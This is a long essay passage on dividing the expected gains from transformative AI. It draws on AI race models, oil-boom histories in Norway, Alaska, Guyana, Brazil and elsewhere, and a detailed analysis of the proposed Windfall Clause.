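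The model assumes that safety always slows a team down. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage questions this in comments published with *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on collaboration. If customers prefer companies that behave responsibly, or if AI must work closely with people to be useful, safer AI may also be more competitive. He also thinks the model is too simple to describe the real race well. The model's results depend on teams benefiting from cutting corners, which is more plausible near the end of the race, when a few weeks could decide who wins, than in an ordinary market.

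### Competing before the surplus exists

People can start competing for shares of the gains from AI long before those gains exist. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at an unknown date. From then on, productivity grows by 30 per cent a year, and each household receives the income from part of a fixed total of AI labour. Richer households get more of this labour. In the main version, a household that is 10 per cent richer than another when the AI arrives gets 10 per cent more.

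Maresca solved the model with two sets of forecasts for when such AI will arrive, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. If every household gets the same amount of AI labour, the one-year interest rate starts at about 3 per cent. If each household's share depends on its wealth, the rate starts at 9.9 per cent with Cotra's forecasts and 16.3 per cent with Metaculus's, which put more weight on AI arriving in the next few years. Lenders demand the higher rates because money they lend doesn't count towards their claim on AI labour.

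Households initially save about 80 per cent of the economy's output. But they all start equally rich and save equally, so nobody gets ahead. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

The model compares two cases in which people expect the same abundance and have logarithmic utility (γ = 1), so returns diminish. When each household's amount of AI labour is already settled, people at first consume more than the economy produces. When the amount depends on wealth, they save most of what they have. Maresca calls this predicted saving extreme and expects real households to respond less, partly because few of them think about AI in this way. The model also leaves out the possibility of building more AI labour, which would make the competition less zero-sum.

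### What rivals said and did

In 2025, governments and companies that predicted vast gains from AI kept competing for them. In July the Trump administration published a plan that promised a new golden age and urged the United States to win the AI race. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither the plan nor the proposal committed its country to sharing its gains.

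Meanwhile, both governments used trade to put pressure on each other. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In August it agreed to let the chip company Nvidia sell China a weaker chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it announced a similar arrangement for a stronger one. In October China tightened its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics, but after talks it suspended the new rules for a year. These deals covered immediate access, money and supplies. Such deals are easier to make than deals about a future surplus because each side can stop delivering as soon as the other does.

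Supporters of chip controls argue that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful, and in the race model, a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. But by Fearon's reasoning, the controls also give China more reason to fear what will happen if it loses.

Companies have also made promises about pacing. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if a responsible rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres. That April, OpenAI said it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

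The argument that abundance encourages cooperation concerns leaders who really foresee how much there will be to share, so none of this refutes it. But some leaders who predict abundance may not believe it, and others may fear domination more than they value wealth. A public forecast of abundance is therefore poor evidence that the person making it will compete less.

Spending on politics is a more costly signal than a promise. Anthropic's donation to a group that supports stronger safeguards, for example, could help pass laws that restrict Anthropic as well. If governments passed and enforced such laws, every company within their jurisdiction would have to comply, so a company could slow down without having to trust its domestic rivals to do the same.

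## Who gained from past resource booms

Several countries have had to divide sudden wealth that resembles the surplus people expect from AI. An oil field can earn billions of dollars a year with few workers, and the money goes first to whoever controls the field.

Oil booms are an imperfect comparison for AI. They are local, so the rest of the world economy carries on, and people who get nothing from the boom can still look for paid work. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to save that might not apply to AI. Oil income also depends on world prices. For example, Smith (2026), in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, describes schools gaining from a war that had raised the state's oil revenue.

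People in oil countries could still work, strike and pay taxes, so they kept some leverage that full automation would remove. In that respect, an AI boom could be worse for ordinary people. But many oil states were poor dictatorships before anyone found oil, whereas many of the leading AI companies are in a rich democracy.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway was already a prosperous democracy when drillers found a large oil field in its part of the North Sea in 1969. The state owned the seabed, took stakes in the fields and eventually taxed oil profits at 78 per cent. Parliament created a savings fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996.

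Norway's sovereign wealth fund held 22.014 trillion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) calls it the largest such fund in the world. At the exchange rate in that article, the fund was worth about $2.5 trillion, or $440,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents.

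No resident can withdraw that money. Since 2001 a guideline has limited what the government spends from the fund to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government first estimated at 4 per cent a year and now estimates at 3. On the September figure, 3 per cent is about $13,000 per resident, and the government spends it on public services along with ordinary tax revenue. Laine's best case for an automated world was a richer and more unequal Norway, but Norwegians still work, and their taxes pay for most of what their government does.

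Alaska chose to pay some of its oil money in cash. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline across the state, voters amended the constitution to save at least a quarter of the royalties in a Permanent Fund. The first deposit was $734,000. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund at $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 per resident.

Lawmakers first planned to pay people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982, and all eligible residents have since received equal dividends each year. The state followed a legal formula based on the fund's earnings until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not bind lawmakers, who have chosen the amount each year since.

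Alaska set its 2026 dividend at $1,000 a person, plus $200 to help with energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Keithley (2026), who campaigns against cuts to the dividend, calculates in *The Friday column* that the state's formula would have given each person about $3,900. He describes the cuts as a tax of $1.8 billion a year.

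That money stays in Alaska. The fund now supplies about two thirds of the revenue the state can spend as it likes, so a smaller dividend leaves more for schools and roads. But a cut of $2,700 takes 10 per cent of the income of someone with $27,000 and 1 per cent of the income of someone with $270,000. Alaska has no state income tax, and its richest residents have good reason to prefer a smaller dividend to the most obvious alternative, which is to introduce one.

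### The Gulf states and Equatorial Guinea

Qatar's output per head is over $70,000, and nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Citizens pay no income tax on their wages, receive free education and healthcare, and mostly work for the state. Migrants do most of the other work. Since 2021 their minimum basic wage has been 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus allowances if the employer doesn't provide food and housing.

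The position of Qatar's migrant workers partly supports the case for ignoring how gains are divided. The basic wage is $3,300 a year, a very small part of Qatar's output per head but more than twice the output per head of Nepal, where many of the workers come from. But few migrants can ever become citizens, and most must eventually leave if they lose their jobs. If machines did their work, Qatar would have no obligation under this arrangement to keep paying them.

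Gulf governments could hire foreigners for nearly every job, yet they support their citizens generously. This is some evidence against the view that rulers share only with people whose labour they need. They may do so partly to prevent unrest. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. This looks like Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an elite that fears revolt pays people instead of giving them power.

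Equatorial Guinea's rulers shared very little of the country's oil wealth. Large-scale production began in the mid-1990s under Teodoro Obiang, who had seized power in 1979. Economic output per head rose from a few hundred dollars to more than $10,000 in little over a decade, but a 2006 household survey found that about three quarters of the population was poor. A French court later convicted Obiang's son, who was also vice-president, of embezzling public money.

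The country could easily have afforded an income floor. Output was $10,000 per head, so a tenth of it would have paid every person $1,000 a year, enough to lift many people out of extreme poverty. But the few people who decided how to spend the money showed hardly any of the small amount of generosity that Bostrom and colleagues' argument requires. The boom has since faded and output per head is now about $7,000, so much of the money that could have paid for a floor is gone.

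### Guyana's boom up to 2026

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, began producing oil in December 2019. By September 2026 it was pumping 902,000 barrels a day and had an economy of $27 billion, according to Cruz (2026) in *Guyana Explained*. That economy amounts to more than $30,000 per person, about five times the level before oil.

Much of this output never becomes Guyanese income. Under a contract signed in 2016, the oil companies may keep up to 75 per cent of production to recover their costs. They split the rest equally with the state and pay it a royalty of 2 per cent. When costs take the full 75 per cent, Guyana therefore receives

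½ × 25% + 2% = 14.5%.

Guyana's government banked nearly $2 billion in oil money in the first half of 2026, about a sixth of the $12 billion the oil field made (Martinez, 2026, *Guyana Banked $2bn of Oil Money in Six Months*).

The state's income has still grown quickly. It earned $3.88 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $2.74 billion budgeted for the whole year, according to The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Earnings Reach US$3.88 Billion* (2026). It earned another $1.26 billion in October, a monthly record, according to the central bank's monthly report, cited in The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Fund Takes Record US$1.26B Month* (2026).

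Guyana's government has spent most of its oil revenue. In 2025 it earned $2.5 billion from oil and withdrew nearly as much from its oil fund (Kaieteur News, *Guyana earned US$2.5B from oil in 2025, withdrew $2.4B*, 2026). For 2026 it planned, for the first time, to withdraw less than the year before (Mendoza, *Guyana's Oil Fund Passes a Turning Point as Withdrawals Fall*, 2026). The fund held about $4 billion in May, or $5,000 per resident.

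Spending now isn't necessarily a mistake in a country that lacks roads and hospitals. Williams (2026), in *Guyana's Debt Has Ballooned Since First Oil, Raising Resource-Curse Fears*, reports that Guyana's public debt rose from $1.8 billion in 2019 to over $7.7 billion in 2026. But the economy grew faster, so debt fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of output. That ratio could rise quickly if oil prices dropped sharply.

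Some of the money has reached people directly. In 2024 the government announced a grant of about $480 for every adult. It helped poor families but was small compared with output per person, and voters had no legal right to another.

| Place | Output per head, rounded | Who decides what happens to the money | What residents receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $90,000 | Parliament | Public services |
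| Alaska | $95,000 | State legislature | $1,200 each in 2026, and public services |
| Qatar | over $70,000 | Ruling family | Generous benefits for citizens, wages for migrants |
| Guyana | over $30,000 | Elected government | Public works and occasional grants |
| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | President and his family | Very little |

### Missing money in Brazilian towns

Brazilian towns share the same national laws but received very different amounts of oil money, so comparing them shows the effect of oil better than comparing countries, which differ in too many other ways. Caselli and Michaels, in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none.

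The state-controlled company Petrobras pumps the oil from rigs far out at sea, using specialist crews from elsewhere. Towns receive royalties according to how much of an oil field lies opposite their stretch of coast, which they couldn't influence. In 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries, the areas that later had oil looked much like the others. The oil also had little effect on other local business. For the towns, it was almost purely a source of income that required no local workers, so their situation is unusually close to that of an automated economy.

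Each real of oil output raised a local government's revenue by about 3 centavos (hundredths of a real). Officials said they spent most of this on the public. Caselli and Michaels checked these claims against census data and administrative records.

| Purpose | Reported spending from each extra real of revenue | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | 18 centavos | More rubbish collection, but more people in slums and no clear change in most other measures |
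| Education | 14 centavos | Three more teachers and two more classrooms per million reais, though not in every test |
| Transport | 13 centavos | No improvement in local roads |
| Health | 10 centavos | No clear change in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No clear increase |

For each extra real of revenue per person that the towns received, the poorest fifth of residents gained about 10 centavos, while average household income showed no clear rise. If the towns had divided the money equally among their residents, everyone's income would have risen by one real.

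Caselli and Michaels suspect that officials stole much of the money or used it to buy votes. In 2008, investigators accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer among the towns, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. In a 2004 survey, 66 per cent of residents there underestimated how much oil money the town received.

Some benefits might have appeared later, since new buildings take time. But the towns had been receiving oil money for years, and a government can send payments to households without building anything. A more serious weakness is that the estimates depend heavily on two areas with very large royalties, though the main results held in a larger sample that included places with onshore oil.

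*The Political Resource Curse* helps to explain why voters don't stop this. In its model, a mayor with a budget τ who steals an amount r provides public services worth

g = θ × (τ − r),

where θ is the mayor's competence. Voters see the services but not the theft. If an averagely competent mayor (θ = 1) steals 1 million from a budget of 10 million, voters see services worth 9 million and may conclude that the mayor is 10 per cent less competent than average. With a budget of 20 million, the mayor can steal 2 million and look no worse.

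Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012) tested this with federal transfers instead of oil royalties. Brazilian towns receive more money when their population passes certain thresholds, so a town just above one gets more than a nearly identical town just below it. The government also audits towns at random, which gave the researchers a measure of corruption. A 10 per cent increase in transfers

- raised the frequency of corruption by 4.7 percentage points, and of severe corruption by 7.3 points;
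- cut the proportion of the mayor's opponents with a university degree by 2.7 points;
- raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 points.

The last result means more money can make politics calmer without making it fairer. Baragwanath Vogel (2020) similarly argues in *The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Corruption* that windfalls from oil royalties attract corrupt candidates and stop voters from telling them apart from honest ones.

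Extra money sometimes benefits residents. Both Brazilian papers cite Stephan Litschig's finding that federal transfers to Brazilian towns in the 1980s improved schooling. *Brazil's Oil Boom and its Effects on Local Economies* also describes research by Guy Michaels, which found that US counties with oil gained income and education without becoming more unequal. But onshore oil production also creates local jobs, which Brazil's offshore rigs did not.

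### Coffee, oil and violence in Colombia

Whether income depends on workers also affects violence. Suppose a Colombian farm worker earns $5 a day picking coffee. If the price of coffee collapses and the wage falls to $3, armed groups can recruit the worker for less. If the price of oil doubles instead, farm wages hardly change, but the local government collects more royalties that armed groups can steal.

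In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2008), Dube and Vargas tested both effects with records of attacks in about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. World markets set the prices of coffee and oil, so they could compare places that produced a lot of either with places that produced none.

Coffee prices fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee-growing municipality, this led to 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more attacks by right-wing paramilitaries and 6 per cent more casualties than in places without coffee. Oil prices rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 per cent in the average one with a pipeline. Higher prices therefore reduced violence in the case of coffee, which needed many workers, and increased it in the case of oil, which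 needed few.

Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil. The researchers checked whether farmers had switched from coffee to coca, the raw material for cocaine, and found no sign that this explained the violence.

The armed groups often took public money through politicians. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets.

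If AI raised the income of machine owners while lowering wages, both changes would push towards more violence. However, Colombia was already fighting a civil war, and its government couldn't protect many towns. In a country with reliable police and courts, people would probably compete for the money in less violent ways, such as the lobbying and litigation that contest theory also describes.

### Whether oil harms democracy

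People who compare AI to oil often claim that oil protects dictators, a view the political scientist Michael Ross has defended for many years. In his 2013 research review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, he finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also links it to the outbreak of civil conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions. He doesn't extend these conclusions to minerals in general.

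One reason for doubt is that countries may depend on oil because they are badly run. Suppose a country produces $10 billion of oil and $40 billion of other goods, so oil makes up 20 per cent of its output. If a civil war destroys three quarters of the other output, oil's share rises to 50 per cent, even though oil production hasn't changed. A researcher comparing countries might then blame oil for the war. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that countries with more resources in the ground tended to have better institutions and faster growth.

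In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2009) also objected that Saudi Arabia and Norway differ in much more than oil, so comparing them reveals little about oil's effects. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with a loss of democracy or a less complete transition to it.

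*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012) replied that the effect of oil had changed over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil in poor countries. Governments then took over the industry and received the money themselves. When the paper allowed for this change in the same data, it found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy after the takeovers.

If they are right, the political danger depends on who receives the income. That supports Drago and Laine's suggestion to watch where governments get their revenue.

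The evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is also stronger than the evidence that it destroys working democracies. Norway, Alaska and Britain became large producers and stayed democratic. Venezuela is the most worrying counterexample. It relied on oil revenue and held competitive elections for four decades from 1958, but later presidents used oil money to weaken the opposition.

van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Botswana and Norway did well when so many other countries did badly. One possible reason is "Dutch disease", in which resource exports push up a country's currency and make its other exports too expensive to sell. Another is the quality of its institutions before the boom. On the second explanation, a windfall mostly strengthens whatever political system it finds.

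### A boom that needed workers

In the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, British factory owners needed large numbers of workers, but those workers may still have waited decades for a share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (2005), estimates that output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840. Real wages stagnated over the same period, and the rate of profit doubled.

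If pay stays the same while output per worker rises by 37 per cent, labour's share falls to 1/1.37, or 73 per cent, of what it was. A 60 per cent share would fall to 44 per cent, provided wages and output are measured with the same prices.

According to Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), wages grew as fast as productivity from about the middle of the nineteenth century. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen argues that new technology first created a shortage of capital, which made profits high. Owners reinvested those profits until there was enough equipment, and wages could then rise. Capital accumulation used to correct itself in this way, but it would no longer do so if machines could replace people.

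Other historians dispute the length of the pause. In Gregory Clark's series, real wages started to climb earlier. Nicholas Crafts accepts that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of income hardly changed.

Both can be true because workers didn't buy the same things they made. Suppose a weaver makes 10 shillings' worth of cloth a week and earns 6, enough for six baskets of food at a shilling each. Later she makes 40 per cent more cloth, worth 14 shillings, and earns 8.4. Her share is still 60 per cent, but if a basket of food now costs 1.4 shillings, she can still buy only six.

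Crafts concludes that anyone seeking a historical case in which labour-saving technology badly damaged labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". Which account is right matters less for workers, because on either one their living standards lagged behind output, and someone who started work in 1800 could have spent a whole career waiting for them to catch up. A transition to an automated economy could bring a similar delay if AI made manufactured goods cheaper while rents and food prices rose.

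### Whether larger windfalls brought milder disputes

Disputes over Alaska's dividend give little sign that abundance makes people care less about shares. The dividend became a regular source of conflict after 2016, when the fund was far larger than it had been in the 1980s. The formula ties the promised payment to the fund's earnings, so the payment also becomes more expensive as the fund grows richer. Paying $3,900 to nearly 600,000 people would cost about $2.3 billion, roughly 60 per cent of the transfer to the state shown in the fund's last annual report.

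Oil made winning more valuable in two disputes in Guyana that had older causes. The country spent five months disputing who had won its 2020 election, just as the first oil money was arriving. Since the oil discoveries, neighbouring Venezuela has also pressed an old claim to about two thirds of Guyana's territory more forcefully. The International Court of Justice had not ruled on the border as of September 2026.

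Norway has much less political conflict over its oil fund, which is more than three times as large per person as Alaska's, but the fund's size may not be the reason. Norway had strong institutions and high taxes before the oil money arrived, and Norwegians don't receive a separate cheque that they can compare with the amount set by law.

None of these windfalls was as large as the surplus in the strongest version of the argument. Even Alaska's full dividend would not cover anyone's living costs for a year. Citizens of the richest Gulf states come closest to that abundance, since many can count on a comfortable life. Part of the dispute there has shifted to who counts as a citizen. Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship since 2024, and with it their claim on the state's benefits.

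### Rules made before the money arrived

Oil revenue rules are a test of the advice to reach agreements early, and their record is mixed.

| Rule | When it was made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's savings fund | 1990, before the first deposit | Still in force |
| Alaska's constitutional duty to save royalties | 1976, before the pipeline opened | Still in force |
| Guyana's contract with the oil companies | 2016, before production | Still in force |
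| Guyana's limits on withdrawals from its fund | 2019, before the first revenue | Replaced in 2021 and loosened in 2024 |
| Chad's law reserving oil money for poverty reduction and future generations | 1999, before production | Rewritten in 2006 |
| Alaska's dividend formula | 1982, after the money arrived | Followed until 2016 |
| Kuwait's duty to save 10 per cent of revenue | 1976, after the money arrived | Followed until 2020, then limited to years with a surplus |

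Two of the five early rules failed within a few years of the first revenue, while both late ones lasted for more than three decades. These cases don't clearly support the idea that early rules last longer, but seven rules are too few to settle the question, and countries that plan ahead may also be better governed in other ways.

How easily a rule can be changed seems to matter more. Alaska's lawmakers can reduce the dividend by themselves, but they can't spend the protected savings unless voters amend the constitution. In Guyana, the companies' share has the strongest protection. The government could loosen its own limits with a majority in parliament, but it can't rewrite the contract without the companies' consent, and it has declined to reopen the terms.

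In Chad, the World Bank acted as an outside enforcer, but a weak one. It helped finance an oil pipeline on condition that the government spend most of the revenue on purposes such as health and education. Oil began to flow in 2003. Once the government was earning its own money, it abolished its fund for future generations and added security to the list of permitted spending. The Bank suspended its loans, but Chad no longer needed them as much, and in 2008 it repaid what it owed on the project and ended the agreement.

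## The Windfall Clause

Chad's government dropped its promises about oil money once it no longer needed the World Bank. An AI company's promise to share a future fortune has the same weakness, because the company would be hardest to compel when the payments came due. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves by contract long before any of them has such a fortune.

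Companies would sign the contract voluntarily with a "distributor", a body set up to receive the money and spend it for the benefit of people everywhere. A company would owe large sums only if its yearly pre-tax profits passed about 1 per cent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues set the threshold as a fraction of world output because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

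### What a company would owe

The payments work like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive bracket of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets only as an illustration.

| Slice of profits, as a percentage of world output | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% |
| 1 to 10% | 20% |
| 10 to 100% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent on the rest. It would pay 0.209 per cent of world output in total, or about a tenth of its profits. At the 2025 world output of $118 trillion, the company would earn $2.36 trillion and pay $247 billion, which is $30 for each of about 8.2 billion people.

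If the company's profits were 15 per cent of world output, it would pay 0.009 + 1.8 + 2.5 = 4.309 per cent of world output by the same steps. That is $5.1 trillion, or $620 a person. The last column below shows the payment per person if the economy were a hundred times larger and the population were unchanged.

| Profits, as a percentage of world output | Share of profits paid | Total payment today | Per person today | Per person, economy 100 times larger |
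|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | $11 billion | $1.30 | $130 |
| 2% | 10% | $247 billion | $30 | $3,000 |
| 5% | 16% | $955 billion | $116 | $11,600 |
| 15% | 29% | $5.1 trillion | $620 | $62,000 |

O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1 per cent of world output. Apple's were about 0.06 per cent in 2018, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco's were above 0.1 per cent. The low rate on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output would let the company and the distributor practise while little was at stake. The record of payments would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

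They sketch three possible distributors. The first is a fund whose experts pay for the most cost-effective projects in fields such as public health. The second would use AI to pursue goals that governments have already agreed on, such as ending hunger. The third is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe suggested splitting the trust into one for every 100,000 people, or about 82,000 trusts.

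All three could pay people in any country, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home. A company might still have to pay tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper with the same title, suggests releasing companies from the promise if their tax and donations together exceeded a reasonable limit.

### Why a company might sign early

A promise to share a windfall costs a company little while the windfall is distant and unlikely. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would then owe $488 billion a year for ever. Discounting each payment by 10 per cent a year and multiplying by the 1 per cent chance gives an expected cost of $649 million in 2019. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414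 million in the same prices.

The figure is somewhat low because they multiply by 0.9 for each year instead of dividing by 1.1, the usual way to apply a 10 per cent discount rate. The usual method gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford. But if the payments were ten years away and the chance of owing them were one in five, the expected cost would be about $410 billion. O'Keefe therefore warns that companies become less likely to sign with each passing year.

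Signing could also work as insurance against losing, since nobody knows which company will win. O'Keefe doubts that this would persuade many boards, because investors can already protect themselves by buying shares in several AI companies. He puts more weight on employees, who are hard to replace and may prefer an employer that has signed. A company might also sign in the hope of avoiding heavier taxes or a government takeover. After the Second World War, the mining company Union Minière offered the Belgian Congo's government a large payment from its uranium profits for similar reasons. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of those profits.

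Directors must act in their company's interest, so O'Keefe and colleagues examined whether they could lawfully commit the company to giving away so much. They concentrated on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts rarely overrule a decision that directors made in good faith, and they judge it by what the directors knew at the time. In 2005 Facebook, then valued at $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth far less when the company granted them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should likewise judge the clause by its expected cost when the company signs it. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to challenge it.

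### When signing would make a race safer

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model in which companies skip safety precautions to finish first. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, so they take fewer risks.

The result depends on how much companies dislike the donations, represented by a number d. If d is 0, a company values the donations as much as money it keeps. If d is 1, a company considers them as bad as a disaster that destroys everything.

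Suppose two companies each think a rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster. In the paper's main example, the risk of disaster is then 23 per cent. If a disaster is worth 0 and winning safely is worth 1, each company can expect 0.58. Now suppose both promise to donate the whole prize, and let d be the value a company loses when the prize is donated, compared with winning safely and keeping it. Neither company then gains by cutting corners, so the risk falls to zero and each can expect 1 − d. They should therefore sign if d is below 0.42.

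With five companies, the risk without a clause is 45 per cent and each company's expected payoff is only 0.33. They should sign if d is below 0.67, so they might sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away. In the model, companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous.

But the leader may regret the promise once it knows how far ahead it is. The table shows what the leader can expect when d = 0.4.

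| Leader's chance of avoiding disaster without a clause | Value to leader with no clause | Value if it must donate everything | Smallest pledge that makes the race fully safe | Value with that pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 63% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 29% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.6 | none needed | 1.0 |

Bova and colleagues conclude that a leader would want to weaken a strong early clause but would still prefer it to no clause. Under their formulas, that is true only in the first row. A leader with a better than 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster would rather abandon a promise to donate everything, and in the two-company example this would happen in about 72 per cent of races. Agreeing a smaller pledge after the companies know their positions would avoid the problem, but they may have little time left to negotiate.

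O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets would also have a weaker effect than a pledge of the whole prize. A winner whose profits were 15 per cent of world output would donate 29 per cent of them. With d = 0.4, this pledge would cut the risk in the two-company race only from 23 to 19 per cent, and the companies would be no better off on average for having signed.

The model also assumes that every competitor signs and believes that the winner will pay. The contract could require all of them to sign before it takes effect, but then a single refusal would stop it.

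### Whether the clause would provide a floor

The clause's rate could be very low in a rich enough world if the only goal were to guarantee everyone a minimum income. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 2.8 per cent of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. If AI companies' combined profits were 30 per cent of output, a flat charge of just over 9 per cent on those profits would raise that amount.

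The illustrative brackets are less suitable for this purpose because the payment depends on how concentrated the profits are. One company with profits equal to 15 per cent of world output would pay 4.3 per cent of world output. Ten companies with 1.5 per cent each would pay a total of 1.1 per cent, and 150 companies with 0.1 per cent each would pay nothing.

The payments would also be unreliable. If a company's profits fell from 2 to 1 per cent of world output, its payment would fall by 96 per cent. The distributor would have to save in good years to guarantee anyone an income. With a low flat rate and some savings, the remaining difficulty would be making the companies pay.

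The clause would also not cover gains that never become AI companies' profits. If several companies sold equally good AI, competition would keep their prices low and most of the gains would go to their customers. A family that received cheap medical advice would benefit directly. But if the main customers were landlords or factory owners who used AI to replace their staff, they could keep the gains because they would not have signed the clause.

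### Whether the clause would share power

The clause could greatly reduce income inequality in an extreme case. Suppose the country where one household takes 90 per cent of income were the whole world, and that household's income were one company's profit. The company would owe about 42 per cent of world output. If the distributor divided this equally, ordinary households' incomes would rise from $500,000 to about $2.6 million, and the Gini coefficient would fall from about 0.9 to 0.48. The richest household would still control the company and have nearly half the world's income to invest each year.

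At less extreme levels of profit, the clause would mainly slow the company's growth. If a company earned 10 per cent a year on its capital and gave away 29 per cent of that, it could still grow by 7.1 per cent a year. This might stop it from pulling further ahead of its rivals, but it would keep what it already owned.

O'Keefe and colleagues say that they largely leave aside who should control advanced AI. They suggest that a company might pay in non-voting shares instead of cash. Even if every company signed the clause, it would therefore not address the objection that a few owners decide what AI is used for.

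### Keeping profits low or moving them

A company could reduce its payments by spending more. If it spent an extra $1.18 trillion on research and its reported profits fell from 2 to 1 per cent of world output, it would owe $11 billion instead of $247 billion. The saving would cover a fifth of the extra spending. O'Keefe now favours a trigger based on the company's market value, which its managers have less reason to hold down. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

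Moving profits to a subsidiary would be harder, because the contract could count the profits of the whole group. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed would not obviously help, since the sale price would count as profit. But *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by John Bridge, then a law student, describes a way around this. Shareholders who privately expect a business unit to produce a windfall could make the company sell the unit to an outside firm in return for that firm's shares, and distribute those shares among themselves. They would then still own part of the AI through a firm that owed nothing under the clause.

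Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed. A commenter on *FHI Report*, O'Keefe's online summary of the proposal, gives the example of a project that earns a 20 per cent return. If a quarter of the profit went to tax and half to meeting the clause, investors would be left with 5 per cent, and many would put their money elsewhere. The most generous companies could then lose the AI race to their competitors.

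O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving new investors shares with a prior claim on the profits. But the commenter, a former equity analyst, replies that a start-up could keep selling these exempt shares until the clause covered only about 1 per cent of the company. O'Keefe says later advice favoured giving the distributor low-ranking shares when the company signs, while they are worth very little.

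### Whether a court could make the winner pay

The AI researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that a company with a windfall would spend enormous sums looking for a loophole. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagines a company with yearly profits of $11 trillion spending up to $10 trillion in one year to escape the clause. Under the illustrative brackets, the company would owe only about $2 trillion at today's world output, so it would have no reason to spend more than that. But $2 trillion is still 200,000 times the $10 million that Leike considers a very generous budget for drafting the contract. He doubts that one side in any court case has ever outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one. A commenter replies that extra spending on lawyers eventually achieves very little, because judges still have to decide on the evidence.

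Bridge worries that an English court might award too little compensation even if it ruled against the company. Courts estimate what the other side would have received, but they ignore losses that are no more than "remote speculation". If a company sold its AI a year before the windfall, a judge might not believe that the lost payments would ever have been worth trillions. Signing the clause costs a company little because a windfall is so unlikely, but that could also keep the damages for breaking it low. Judges would have much less reason to doubt the losses if the profits had already arrived.

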